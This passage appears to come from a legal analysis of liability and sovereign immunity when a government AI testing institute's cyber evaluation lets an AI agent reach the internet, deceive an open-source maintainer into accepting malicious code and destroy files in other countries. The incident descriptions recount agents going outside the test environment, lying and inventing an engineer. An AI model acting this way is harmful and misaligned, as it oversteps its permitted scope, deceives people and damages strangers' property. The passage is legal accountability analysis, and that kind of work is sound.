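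The Texas firm could also approach its representatives in Congress. On 30 September 2026, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents, where METR's president gave the evidence published as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026). Senators can summon the American companies whose models AISI tested, but they cannot compel British officials in London to appear.

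In the reversed example, the British firm could write to the Department of Commerce's inspector general, who can examine the centre's records without its consent. Inspectors general work inside the departments they investigate but also report to Congress. Their independence is limited because the president can remove them. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025.

### METR's review of AISI

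AISI arranged its own outside review. In August 2026 it said it intended to work with METR and that the two were still settling the scope. METR does not appear to have published any findings by the start of December, and AISI listed no such review among its posts up to 26 October.

AISI did not wait for one before it resumed testing. It had paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluations, having tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests. The NCSC supported this work, giving AISI expert help from outside the institute but still within the government.

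METR's earlier investigation of OpenAI suggests what its review of AISI might involve. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from the company. They concentrated on events between 7 and 13 July, and their scope excluded earlier episodes during training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Even investigators under no financial pressure can miss something important if it falls outside the agreed dates.

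METR is independent of the British government, but its predecessor, ARC Evals, was among the first partners of the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government team that became AISI, in 2023. METR runs tests similar to AISI's, which gives it the expertise to judge AISI's methods but may make it more sympathetic to common practices in the field. A victim would want the review to cover AISI's decisions about internet access and the wrong prompt, as well as the behaviour of Mythos 5. AISI (2026) has accepted that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. METR cannot order AISI to change its practices or pay anyone.

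### Whether AISI needs a statute

The usual argument for putting AISI on a statutory footing concerns its access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI cannot compel companies to share their models and that only legislation could change this. They say the White House asked developers in September to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Access resumed after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a report of the reversal on 12 October. An Act of Parliament might not have prevented the interruption, because Britain would have struggled to enforce it against American companies following their own government's request.

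Foreign victims have other reasons to want a statute. Parliament could name the minister responsible for AISI, require an outside check before dangerous tests and give people abroad a way to complain. A later government would then need Parliament's agreement to remove those protections. The American centre shows how quickly informal arrangements can change. It lost two directors in a few months. It also stopped publishing its research, and ABC News reported that in August Congress began asking why.

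The case for flexibility is that AISI has to keep up with a fast-moving technology. Kyle could redirect its work with a letter, and AISI could redesign its tests within about two months of the incident. Detailed legal rules might also have preserved old mistakes. AISI once considered open internet access an acceptable risk, and an Act based on 2024 practice could have treated it as acceptable too. Companies may cooperate more readily with a research body than with a regulator, and *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AISI, 2026) stressed that the institute was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

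A statute giving AISI legal powers could leave victims worse off, because Parliament often protects public bodies from lawsuits when it grants them such powers. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, for example, shields the Financial Conduct Authority from claims for damages unless it acts in bad faith or breaches human rights. AISI has no comparable protection now, but a government drafting an AISI bill might add it.

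The arguments for flexibility mostly concern how AISI designs its tests, and they give little reason to leave it unclear who answers when a test harms someone. Parliament could settle that in a short Act and leave the technical methods to AISI. Ministers could start without legislation by publishing terms of reference that name the responsible minister and give foreign parties somewhere to complain. Opening the ombudsman to people like the German freelancer would require amending the 1967 Act.

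## Suing in the country that ran the test

Sovereign immunity protects a state in other countries' courts but not in its own, where its liability depends on statutes its legislature has passed. Nobody could sue the British Crown in tort (for a civil wrong, such as negligence or trespass, that a court can compensate) until Parliament passed the Crown Proceedings Act 1947, a year after the US Congress passed the Federal Tort Claims Act. Both statutes treat the government like a private person, with exceptions. Congress made an exception for injuries in foreign countries, so a victim in Britain has very little chance against the American government, while victims in Texas or Germany have a real chance against the British government.

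### Finding a person at fault

Section 2 of the 1947 Act makes the Crown liable for torts that its "servants or agents" commit, but only if the victim would also have had a claim against that servant or agent personally. A victim could argue that an AI agent is one of the Crown's agents, but would probably fail. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, was written on behalf of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), it concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, as an employer is for an employee's wrongs, because the system is not a legal person. The law firm HSF Kramer regards the point as untested, but the 1947 Act refers to a claim against the servant or agent "or his estate", and nobody can sue a piece of software or its estate.

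The claimant therefore has to show that a human being was careless. An employer can be vicariously liable for an employee's careless use of AI. At AISI, a court might examine the conduct of whoever approved open internet access, whoever gave the agents the wrong prompt, and whoever let the test run without live monitoring. The claimant would not need to know their names at the outset. The claim could still fail if the harm came from a series of small lapses, none negligent in itself. In that case a private company might be liable for running a badly organised test, but the Crown is directly liable only for breaching a few duties, such as those it owes its own staff, those that come with controlling property, and statutory duties that also bind private persons.

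Section 2(6) also requires the Crown to have appointed the careless officer, directly or indirectly, and normally to have paid them entirely from public funds. If a researcher on loan from a university made the mistake while still on its payroll, the claimant might have to sue the university instead.

The government has one defence that a private person would not have, called Crown act of state. Under this doctrine, English courts will not hold the government liable in tort for certain sovereign acts abroad that are closely tied to foreign policy, such as lawful military operations. AISI ran its test in Britain as scientific research, so the defence should not apply.

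### Negligence towards a stranger

Whittaker points out in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the taskforce's statement does not cover the use of AI by public authorities. The statement's reasoning is still useful because the 1947 Act generally puts the Crown in the position of a private person. Whittaker, who advised on the statement, says it concludes that a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm.

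A claimant must first show that the defendant owed them a duty of care. English judges readily find one when the defendant's actions cause physical damage, even if the two sides have never met. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held that a ginger beer manufacturer owed a duty to the people who would drink its product. Public bodies are not generally exempt. In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2018), the Supreme Court held the police liable to a passer-by whom officers had knocked over while arresting a suspect.

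AISI might object that the agent did the damage, not AISI's staff. The Home Office tried a similar argument in *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), after young offenders in its custody escaped at night from an island camp and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the supervising officers could owe the yacht's owner a duty, because they controlled the boys and could foresee what the boys would do to get away. AISI's position is weaker, because the boys made their own choices, whereas AISI started the agent, gave it a target and connected it to the internet. But the yacht was moored close to the island, and the judges were thinking of owners nearby. AISI could say that it had no comparable group of likely victims in mind. *Donoghue* seems the better comparison, because the agent tried to put malicious code into software that strangers would install.

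The claimant would also have to show that this kind of harm was foreseeable, but not that every step leading to it was. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an unexpected explosion burned him. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps within reach of children. Similarly, it would be enough to show that a reasonable tester, knowing what AISI knew from the warnings before July, would have expected an agent with hacking tools and open internet access to damage someone else's computer. AISI need not have foreseen that the agent would invent an engineer in Germany.

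It is harder to decide whether AISI was careless. AISI has described its test settings as "common practice in frontier AI evaluations", and courts usually judge skilled people by the standards of their profession, a rule that goes back to *Bolam v Friern Hospital* (1957). The Compensation Act 2006 also allows a judge to consider whether a precaution would have prevented or discouraged a desirable activity, and testing dangerous models before criminals can use them is clearly desirable.

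But under a later case, *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a common practice is no defence if it does not stand up to logical analysis. AISI already restricted internet traffic in its other evaluations, and its own guidelines recommend matching each test's isolation to its design. A judge could reasonably conclude that AISI failed to take an easy precaution. Carelessness over the wrong prompt would be even easier to prove, since no profession approves of giving the wrong instructions. The claimant would have a good chance of proving carelessness, but could still fail.

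Causation is easier to prove for the complaint about internet access than for the complaint about the prompt. The agent could not have reached the project on GitHub if its connection had been restricted, but it might have done so even with the correct prompt, since some agents with correct prompts also went outside the test. The maintainer's decision to accept the code would probably not break the chain of causation, because the agent had set out to deceive the maintainer into accepting it.

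Lavy and colleagues also considered cases in which several parties carelessly contributed to the same harm, but no single contribution was sufficient or necessary to cause it. According to Mishcon de Reya, they saw no reason in principle why a court could not hold each party liable for a "material contribution" to harm from AI. This could help a claimant who blamed both AISI and a model's developer. A judge could also reduce the Texas firm's damages if the firm had kept no backups, but would be less likely to criticise it for installing a routine update.

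### Destroyed files and lost income

Most of the money in the working example depends on how the court classifies the losses. In negligence, English law generally allows claimants to recover for damage to their property and for income lost because of that damage. Financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to their property is called "pure economic loss", and is generally not recoverable.

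*Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973) shows how this rule can divide a single claim. Contractors carelessly cut the power cable to a steel factory while metal was melting in its furnace. The Court of Appeal awarded the factory £368 for the damaged metal and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. It refused £1,767 for four more melts the factory could not carry out while the power was off, because that loss did not come from the damaged metal.

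On this approach, if the Texas firm proves negligence, it should recover the $10,000 for its hardware and compensation for the work and business it lost because that hardware broke. A claim for files deleted from machines that still work is harder. The firm could rely on *R v Whiteley* (1991), a criminal case about a hacker who deleted and altered files on university computers. The Court of Appeal held that he had damaged the disks by rearranging their magnetic particles, even though the disks still worked. Parliament later narrowed that rule for criminal cases, and a judge in a civil case would not have to follow it.

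The firm could also argue that the files themselves are property. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 confirms that a digital thing can be property even if it fits neither of the two traditional categories. It leaves judges to decide which digital things qualify, and they have been reluctant to treat mere information as property. If both arguments failed, the firm would lose much of the remaining $240,000. The rule on pure economic loss has an exception for a defendant who took responsibility for the claimant's finances, as an adviser might, but AISI had never dealt with the firm.

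### Which country's law applies

An English court may have to apply another country's law to the claim. Rome II, a retained EU regulation, determines which country's law applies in civil and commercial matters, but it excludes a state's liability for exercising state authority. The Private International Law (Miscellaneous Provisions) Act 1995 covers the excluded cases. A safety test could fall under either set of rules, because AISI acts for the government but uses no special legal powers, and private companies run the same tests. The choice may not matter much, because both sets of rules start with the law of the place where the damage happened. That would be Texas law for the Texas firm and German law for the freelancer.

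Both also allow exceptions. In *Zubaydah v Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office and others* (2023), a Palestinian whom the CIA had held in six countries alleged that British intelligence officers sent questions for his interrogators while knowing about the torture. The UK Supreme Court held by four votes to one that English law governed the claim, although all the injuries had happened elsewhere. The test under the 1995 Act was whether English law was "substantially more appropriate" than the law of each of the six countries. The court reasoned that Zubaydah had not chosen to be in any of them and had not known where he was being held. The British officers had not cared where he was, and they had acted in London in an official capacity.

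German law seems more likely to apply to the freelancer's claim, and Texas law to the firm's. The freelancer could argue for English law because AISI, like the defendants in *Zubaydah*, was indifferent to where its victims were and acted officially from Britain. But the freelancer chose to live and work in Germany and kept the damaged computers there. The UK Supreme Court also emphasised that *Zubaydah* was unusual. It distinguished *Belhaj v Straw*, an earlier case in which foreign law had applied, partly on the ground that one claimant had strong connections with Libya.

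This could help the freelancer. In 1995 the Higher Regional Court in Karlsruhe held that deleting data from a disk can infringe the disk owner's property rights under the German Civil Code. The freelancer could then recover for files on working machines without persuading a judge to extend *Whiteley*. The British government would probably reply that Germany has separate rules for the liability of its own officials, and that a court should not stretch those rules to cover British officials. The firm has less to gain, because Texas courts also generally refuse compensation for purely economic loss in negligence. Either claimant would probably need an expert witness on foreign law.

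### Human rights claims

The Human Rights Act 1998 also allows victims to sue public authorities in British courts for breaching the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, correspondence and possessions. A claimant under the Act would not face the rules about careless servants and pure economic loss. But the Convention covers only people within a state's jurisdiction, which normally means its territory.

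In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights applied this rule to British surveillance of two men living abroad. Privacy International's *Judgment says that UK cannot digitally spy on people outside its borders* quotes the court's holding that private communications are interfered with where someone intercepts, searches, examines and uses them, which here was Britain. The court found a violation of the men's right to private life but awarded them no money for the violation, holding that the finding was sufficient.

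The ruling would help a foreign party whose emails an agent had copied to AISI's machines in Britain and searched there. It would help the victims in the working example much less. The court observed in the same judgment that a state interferes with possessions where the possessions are, not where their owner is, and the freelancer's files were in Germany. The freelancer could argue that commands sent from London make this a British interference, but the court has been unwilling to base jurisdiction on effects alone. In *Duarte Agostinho v Portugal* (2024), it refused to let six young people in Portugal sue 32 other countries over the effects of those countries' greenhouse gas emissions.

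Even a successful claimant might receive little under the 1998 Act. A British court awards damages only when it considers them necessary to give the victim "just satisfaction". Claimants also normally have only one year to sue. Negligence is the better claim for someone whose main complaint is a destroyed computer.

### Suing the United States

In the reversed example, the American centre at NIST runs the test and a British firm loses its files. The Federal Tort Claims Act makes the United States liable for property loss that its employees cause through negligence at work, if a private person would be liable under the law of the place where the employees acted. This would put the British firm in much the same position as the Texas firm in England, except that the Act excludes "any claim arising in a foreign country".

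For years, some American courts read that exception narrowly. If officials in the United States had carelessly planned something that hurt a person abroad, these courts treated the claim as arising where the planning took place. The Supreme Court rejected this approach in *Sosa v Alvarez-Machain* (2004). The US Drug Enforcement Administration had arranged for a group of Mexicans to seize a doctor, Humberto Alvarez-Machain, in Mexico and bring him to Texas for arrest. After his acquittal, he sued the government for false arrest. The Court held that the exception bars every claim based on an injury suffered in a foreign country, wherever the wrongful act or omission took place. Under that rule, the British firm would lose even if NIST staff had made all their mistakes in Maryland.

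The firm might avoid the exception if it had kept its files on a rented server in Virginia. It could then argue that the damage happened in the United States, although the government would reply that the financial loss occurred in Britain. Two London companies could therefore have different rights because one stored its data in the United States and the other in Britain.

A claim that got this far would face the exception for discretionary functions, which protects decisions that involve judgement and that officials could base on public policy, even if they made them carelessly. Giving agents open internet access to make a test realistic looks like such a decision, but sending the wrong prompt does not. The Supreme Court held in *Berkovitz v United States* (1988) that the exception does not protect an official who breaks a specific mandatory rule. A written ban on open internet access would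 therefore make it easier to sue if someone ignored it, which gives an agency a perverse reason to keep its safety rules vague.

Congress also excluded claims arising from misrepresentation or deceit. The government could argue that the agent's lies to the maintainer caused the whole loss. The claimant would answer that the complaint is really about the government's failure to contain the agent, and that the agent lied to someone else. *Block v Neal* (1983) gives this answer some support, because the Supreme Court allowed a homeowner to sue a federal agency for carelessly supervising a builder even though the agency might also have given misleading information. No court appears to have decided how the exception applies to lies told by software.

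### Suing the European Union

If the AI Office had run the test, both victims could sue the EU in the General Court in Luxembourg, whatever their nationality. Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU to compensate for damage that its institutions or staff cause in performing their duties. Under *Bergaderm v Commission* (2000), the claimant must prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to give rights to individuals, actual damage, and a direct causal link between the breach and the damage.

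No EU rule deals specifically with careless AI tests. The victims could rely on the duty of diligence, which requires EU bodies to examine the relevant facts carefully. The EU courts have awarded damages for breaches of this duty. In *European Ombudsman v Staelen* (2017), the Court of Justice ordered the ombudsman to pay a woman €7,000 for mishandling her complaint. It is less clear that the duty extends to people who have no dealings with the institution.

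The victims would also have to show that the breach was serious enough. When an institution has a lot of discretion, this means showing that it manifestly and gravely disregarded the limits of that discretion. The AI Office could defend open internet access as a judgement within its discretion, much as an American agency could, but it would have a weaker defence for a wrong prompt. If the victims succeeded, they would not face the English rule on pure economic loss. In *Mulder* (1992), the Court of Justice held that the European Community, the EU's predecessor, had to compensate dairy farmers for income they lost because of unlawful milk quotas.

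### Likely awards, costs and deadlines

The table below applies these rules to the working example and the reversed version. It assumes that the claimants can prove carelessness and causation, that the damage happened on 28 July 2026 and the victims learned who was responsible that same day, and that the British firm kept its computers and files in Britain.

| | Texas firm suing Britain | German freelancer suing Britain | British firm suing the United States |
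|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Likely to recover $10,000 | Likely to recover €2,000 | Nothing |
| Work and business lost because machines broke | Likely to recover | Likely to recover | Nothing |
| Files on machines that still work | Uncertain | Likely under German law, uncertain under English law | Nothing |
| Income lost without damage to the victim's own property | Unlikely to recover | Unlikely to recover | Nothing |
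| Deadline for the first formal step | July 2028 under Texas law, July 2032 under English law | End of 2029 under German law, July 2032 under English law | July 2028 |

The deadlines in England vary because an English court that applies foreign law normally applies that law's time limits too. The Texas firm should assume it has two years. In the United States, a claimant must send the agency a claim for a specific sum within two years and can sue only after the agency refuses it or fails to decide within six months. After a written refusal, the claimant has six months to sue. Claims against the EU have a five-year limit.

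Suing the British government has a large advantage for a victim who knows little about the test, because English procedure generally requires each side to disclose documents that hurt its case as well as those that help it. The claimant could obtain agent transcripts, approval records and warnings that AISI has no duty to give the public. HSF Kramer expects disputes over AI tests to depend on the record of which safeguards were in place and why. But the government could ask to keep sensitive material secret. In *Zubaydah* the parties agreed to a declaration that allows the government to apply for a closed procedure, in which the judge considers evidence that the claimant cannot see.

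Expense is a bigger problem for the freelancer than for the firm. The fee for starting a money claim of this size in England is generally 5 per cent of its value, capped at £10,000, so the freelancer would pay about €2,000 before any lawyers' bills. The losing side normally pays part of the winner's costs. For claims between £25,000 and £100,000, fixed scales often limit how much the loser pays, but a judge could decide that a case about foreign law and autonomous agents was too complex for them. The Texas firm might also have to deposit money against the government's costs because it is based abroad. Claimants from Germany are normally exempt because Germany, unlike the United States, is bound by the 2005 Hague Convention on court judgments.

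In the United States each side usually pays its own lawyers, and the Federal Tort Claims Act caps the claimant's legal fees at 25 per cent of a court award. The EU's General Court in Luxembourg charges no fee to start a case, but the loser normally pays the winner's costs. The claimant also needs a lawyer qualified to appear before a court in the European Economic Area.

If the freelancer has an even chance of recovering €40,000, the claim is worth €20,000 on average, and lawyers and experts could cost that much well before a trial. The freelancer would do better to start by asking the Cabinet Office, which took over AISI from the abolished DSIT, to settle. The government would also have to pay lawyers to defend the case, and it might rather pay the claim than disclose how AISI approved the test.

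## Suing in the victim's country despite sovereign immunity

The Texas firm and the German freelancer would both find it easier to sue at home, with lawyers who know the local rules, but the British government would ask either court to dismiss the claim because of sovereign immunity. Immunity only stops another country's courts from deciding whether Britain did anything wrong, so a victim who loses on this ground can still sue in London if the deadline there has not passed.

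### Sovereign acts and private acts

In *The Kingdom of Bahrain (Appellant) v Shehabi and another (Respondents)*, Lloyd-Jones, Hamblen and Simler (2026) explained immunity through two principles of international law. States are equals, so none should put another on trial, but each state also has authority over what happens in its own territory, including harm that another state does there. Courts and legislatures have made exceptions to immunity to reconcile these principles.

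One exception covers private acts. As governments began running businesses such as railways and merchant ships, courts in many countries stopped protecting them from lawsuits over activities that a private company could also carry on. Most countries now limit immunity to sovereign acts, meaning exercises of governmental power such as policing or military operations. German courts applied this distinction to two injury claims in the 1950s. They allowed a claim against Denmark over the careless driving of a bus owned by its state railway. In the other case, British army officers had sent a haulier into the Soviet zone to collect military equipment, and Soviet forces had held the haulier captive for several months. The courts dismissed the haulier's claim against Britain.

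No court appears to have decided whether an offensive AI test is a sovereign or a private act. The victims would argue that it is private, because AISI used no special legal powers and companies run similar tests. A leading German decision supports this approach. In 1963 the Federal Constitutional Court let a repair firm sue Iran over work on the heating at its embassy, reasoning that an act should be classified by its nature rather than its purpose. Anyone can hire a repair firm, so the contract was a private act even though the embassy was used for diplomacy.

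The British government would reply that it tests models to protect national security, using secret information about attackers that companies mostly lack. Some courts do take an act's setting into account. In *Littrell v United States (No 2)* (1995), the English Court of Appeal held the United States immune from a claim over careless treatment at an American military hospital in England, although private hospitals treat patients too. But AISI is a civilian body, and ministers have described its tests as scientific research. A court that followed the German approach would probably treat the July test as a private act, though a judge who gave more weight to national security could reasonably disagree.

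### Exceptions for injury and property damage

The territorial tort exception covers certain kinds of injury and damage in the country where the victim sues. It began with traffic accidents and similar insurable risks, but the main statutes and treaties now extend it to sovereign acts. A victim can therefore rely on it without showing that the test was a private act, but must still show a kind of loss the exception covers and a close enough connection with the country.

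| Rule | Loss covered | Where the act or its author must be | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act 1976 | Death, injury, and damage to or loss of property | The whole tort must take place in the United States, as courts read the Act | In force |
| UK State Immunity Act 1978, section 5 | Death, injury, and damage to or loss of tangible property | An act or omission in the UK must cause the harm, but its author can be abroad | In force |
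| European Convention on State Immunity, Article 11 | Injury and damage to tangible property | The events that caused the harm, and their author, must be in the country of the lawsuit | In force between eight states, including Britain and Germany |
| UN Convention on Jurisdictional Immunities, Article 12 | Death, injury, and damage to or loss of tangible property | The act must take place at least partly in the country of the lawsuit, with its author there at the time | Not in force, with 25 of the 30 ratifications it needs |

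Broken hardware is clearly tangible property. A rule that covers it probably also covers income the victim lost because a machine broke. In the UK Supreme Court's *Armstead v Royal & Sun Alliance Insurance Company Ltd*, which concerned negligence rather than immunity, someone carelessly damaged a driver's hired car, and she recovered the money she owed the hire company as a result. Deleted files are less clearly tangible property if the machine still works, and purely financial loss falls outside the British and treaty rules. The American Act refers only to "property", which gives a court more room to include files.

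Neither treaty exception would help the victims in the working example, because AISI's staff were in Britain. The UN Convention's drafters meant its exception to exclude accidents that cross borders. Their commentary gives the example of exported explosives that go off through negligence, and harmful software that spreads abroad by accident seems little different. Some drafters thought diplomacy or insurance would protect such victims well enough.

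### The Texas firm and *Doe v Ethiopia*

A man who used the name Kidane in court brought the leading American case on remote hacking. He had left Ethiopia, received asylum in the United States, and lived in Maryland. He alleged that in late 2012 or early 2013 he opened an email attachment that installed FinSpy, a spyware program available only to governments. He alleged that the program recorded what he and his family did on the computer and communicated with a server in Ethiopia.

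The federal appeals court in Washington held that Ethiopia was immune. Henderson (2017), in *John Doe v. The Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia*, wrote for the court that the "entire tort" had to take place in the United States, including the act that led to the injury. The infection was complete only when Kidane opened the attachment in Maryland, but the people responsible were abroad when they formed the intention to spy, did the programming and began sending the spyware.

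Kidane compared the spyware to a package of anthrax mailed from abroad, which the same court had suggested in an earlier case would inflict its injury entirely in the United States. The judges dismissed that suggestion as a passing remark that did not bind them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that helped represent Kidane, then asked the court to rehear the case, arguing that the new ruling conflicted with the earlier one (EFF 2017).

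Hayward (2017), in *Misinterpreting the 'Entire Tort' Requirement of the FSIA's Noncommercial Tort Exception*, called the decision a "dramatic, unexplained departure" from precedent. The law firm Anderson Kill points out that Congress excluded malicious prosecution claims from the tort exception. The firm argues that this exclusion seems pointless if the exception never covered acts abroad, because a foreign state would be unlikely to bring a malicious prosecution entirely within the United States. This is a fair point, but Congress took much of the list of exclusions from the Federal Tort Claims Act and may not have considered each item.

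The structure of the Act also supports the court's reading. Congress expressly extended the commercial activity exception to acts abroad with a "direct effect" in the United States, but left those words out of the tort exception. Appeals courts in New York and Cincinnati have also required the entire tort to take place in the United States.

AISI's staff made their careless decisions in Britain, so the Texas firm would probably lose its whole claim, for both hardware and data. The firm could sue in Texas, where the Washington court's rulings are not binding, but it would have to persuade a judge to depart from the rulings of several appeals courts. It would also face exclusions for discretionary decisions and deceit, like those in the Federal Tort Claims Act. Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* (2016) reported that the trial judge in *Doe* refused to apply the exclusion for discretionary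 decisions to illegal conduct. The appeals court did not decide that point.

The commercial exception would probably not help the firm either. If it applied, the firm could claim the full $250,000, because this exception has neither of those exclusions and is not limited to tangible property. The US Supreme Court held in *Republic of Argentina v Weltover* (1992) that a state acts commercially when it behaves like a private player in a market. Companies do pay for tests like AISI's, but AISI sold nothing, and research for a government's own use is not obviously trade. The firm would also have to show that its loss followed immediately from the test, although the maintainer had accepted and released the code in between.

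The outcome could be different if AISI ran a test from the San Francisco office it announced in 2024. The careless act and the damage might then both be in the United States.

### The British firm and *Shehabi v Bahrain*

English courts have reached the opposite conclusion about the same spyware. Saeed Shehabi and Moosa Mohammed, Bahraini activists who live in Britain, say that Bahrain's agents infected their computers with FinSpy from about September 2011, and that they suffered psychiatric injury when they found out in 2014. Bahrain denies this, and no court has yet decided whether it is true. Bahrain also claimed immunity, but lost in the High Court in 2023, in the Court of Appeal in 2024 and, by three to two, in the UK Supreme Court on 27 July 2026, the day before AISI discovered what its own AI agents were doing.

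In the majority judgment, Lloyd-Jones and colleagues relied mainly on the wording of section 5, which requires "an act or omission in the United Kingdom" that causes the harm. They saw no reason why this had to be the first act or the only one. The European Convention also requires whoever caused the harm to be present in the country. The judges concluded that Parliament, which knew about that condition, had left it out deliberately. They held that a state can act in Britain by "automated or remote means" while its agents stay abroad. Otherwise, they pointed out, a state that sent an assassin to Britain could be sued, but a state that killed the same person with a remotely controlled drone would be immune. They gave little weight to the American cases because Congress had written "the tortious act" rather than "an act".

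Lord Leggatt, one of the two dissenting judges, argued that people act where they are, so someone who fires a rifle across the River Tweed from the Scottish bank acts in Scotland, even if the bullet hits a person in England. Parliament passed the 1978 Act partly so that Britain could join the European Convention, and Leggatt thought it implausible that Parliament had meant the same Act to break that treaty. He also observed that nobody had found a case in any country where a court had denied immunity when the state's agent was abroad, and the majority accepted that they had not seen one.

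The dissent seems to have the better argument on international practice, but the majority seems to have the better reading of the text, because another section of the same Act expressly mentions presence in the United Kingdom. Leggatt accepted that the drone example had force but thought it was a reason to negotiate a new treaty.

Under the ruling, the British firm in the reversed example could sue the United States in England even if every NIST employee involved had stayed in Maryland. The American government would try to distinguish the case in two ways. First, Bahrain's agents allegedly chose their victims, whereas nobody at NIST chose the firm. Second, Lloyd-Jones and colleagues required an act attributable to the foreign state and said that a victim's own acts do not count, and the firm had installed the harmful update itself.

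The firm could respond that NIST started the agent and gave it an attack to carry out, so the government could not easily disown the method the agent used. The firm would also point out that the code, once installed, destroyed files on machines in Britain. No court appears to have applied the ruling to an agent that picked its own target.

The firm could then claim for its hardware and the income it lost because machines broke. It might still be unable to recover most of its other losses. To claim for files wiped from machines that still work, it would have to persuade the court that wiping a disk damages it. Leggatt criticised the majority's rule because it would expose a foreign state to a lawsuit for hacking that caused one person psychiatric injury, but not for hacking that caused huge financial losses.

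The firm might also be able to claim for the data losses under section 3 of the Act, which removes immunity for commercial, professional and similar activities that a state carries on "otherwise than in the exercise of sovereign authority". Section 3 covers more than tangible property, but the firm would have to show that the test was a private act. Even if it could claim only for hardware, the firm would do better than in the United States, where it would recover nothing from the government.

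Victims in other countries may benefit from the decision because Singapore, South Africa and Malawi use the same wording as section 5, and Australia's wording is close to it. Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government expects courts in countries with similar laws to study the decision closely.

### The freelancer in a German court

Germany has no general statute on sovereign immunity, but it is a party to the European Convention. Article 11 would not help the freelancer because AISI's staff were not in Germany. But Germany has opted into Article 24, which lets its courts hear any case against a Convention state that they could hear against a state outside the Convention, provided they respect the immunity that international law gives to sovereign acts. A German court could therefore hear the claim if it decided that AISI's test was a private act.

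The freelancer could then seek the whole €40,000, because the exception for private acts is not limited to tangible property. The Karlsruhe ruling on deleted data would also make it easier to claim for files on working machines than it is under English law. German courts normally have jurisdiction over a tort if the damage happened in Germany. If the judge had serious doubts about the international rule on immunity, he or she would have to refer the question to the Federal Constitutional Court, which could cause a long delay.

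A German judgment would also be useful in Britain. Under the 1978 Act, British courts must generally treat a final judgment against the United Kingdom as conclusive if it comes from another Convention country and an exception like those in the Act removed Britain's immunity. The Texas firm could not use this rule because the United States is not a party to the Convention. The freelancer therefore has a better chance at home than the firm, but the whole case could fail if the court treated the test as a sovereign act.

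### Seizing property and waiving immunity

A separate immunity protects a state's property from seizure, so a victim can win a judgment and still be unable to collect it. In Britain, the 1978 Act generally allows a creditor to seize property that a foreign state uses for commercial purposes, but not an embassy building. In *Alcom v Colombia* (1984), the House of Lords also protected an embassy's ordinary bank account, because the embassy used it for more than commercial transactions.

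Under American law, someone who wins a case under the tort exception to sovereign immunity can usually seize a foreign state's property only if the state has waived its immunity or the property is insurance money that covers the claim. In 1976, agents of Chile killed Orlando Letelier, a former Chilean ambassador, and Ronni Moffitt, a colleague, with a car bomb in Washington. Their families won a judgment of about $5 million against Chile in 1980. In 1984, an appeals court in New York refused to let them seize the assets of Chile's national airline to pay it.

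A state can waive either immunity, but waiving one does not waive the other. Under the 1978 Act, a state that agrees in writing to accept the jurisdiction of British courts does not also allow anyone to seize its property. A state can also submit to their jurisdiction by defending a case on its merits without first claiming immunity, or by treaty. Mondaq, a legal publisher, reported that the UK Supreme Court held in 2026 that states had submitted to the English courts by joining a convention on investment disputes.

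The victims in the working example have no contract with AISI, and no treaty waives immunity for accidents in AI tests. They could still ask the British government not to claim immunity, though they wouldn't need to if governments adopted a general waiver as a reform. Britain would have little legal reason to agree. It might do so to avoid the embarrassment of claiming immunity after admitting that its controls were too loose, but it would probably prefer to offer a settlement.

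### Contractors and borrowed immunity

Private companies are easier to sue unless they can share the immunity of the government they work for. WhatsApp sued NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells the Pegasus spyware to governments, in California in 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 users. NSO argued that it was immune because it had acted for foreign states. The federal appeals court in San Francisco rejected the argument in 2021. It held that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act sets out which organisations are immune and that a private company like NSO is not among them.

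In 2024 the trial judge held that NSO had broken computer crime laws and WhatsApp's terms of service. In 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and about $167 million in punitive damages, which the judge reduced to about $4 million.

Under this ruling, an outside company that had run part of AISI's test could not rely on British immunity in California. Courts elsewhere might allow it to. In *Butters v Vance International* (2000), the federal appeals court in Richmond, Virginia, held that an American security company shared Saudi Arabia's immunity when it followed Saudi orders. That rule might not protect a contractor that sent agents the wrong prompt, because nobody had ordered it to. Individual officials have separate immunities, which matter most in a prosecution.

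A British contractor that had never dealt with anyone in Texas might have a simpler defence against the Texas firm. The US Supreme Court held in *Walden v Fiore* (2014) that a defendant must have its own connection with the state where the court sits, and that injuring someone who lives there is not enough. The firm would have a stronger case if the contractor had its headquarters in the United States and the firm sued it there.

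The British firm in the reversed example has a reason to look for an American contractor to sue, because the rule that bars claims against the US government for injuries abroad does not protect the government's contractors. Contractors have a different defence if they did what the government lawfully authorised. But in *Campbell-Ewald v Gomez* (2016), the US Supreme Court held that a contractor loses this defence if it breaks the government's instructions.

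### The model's developer

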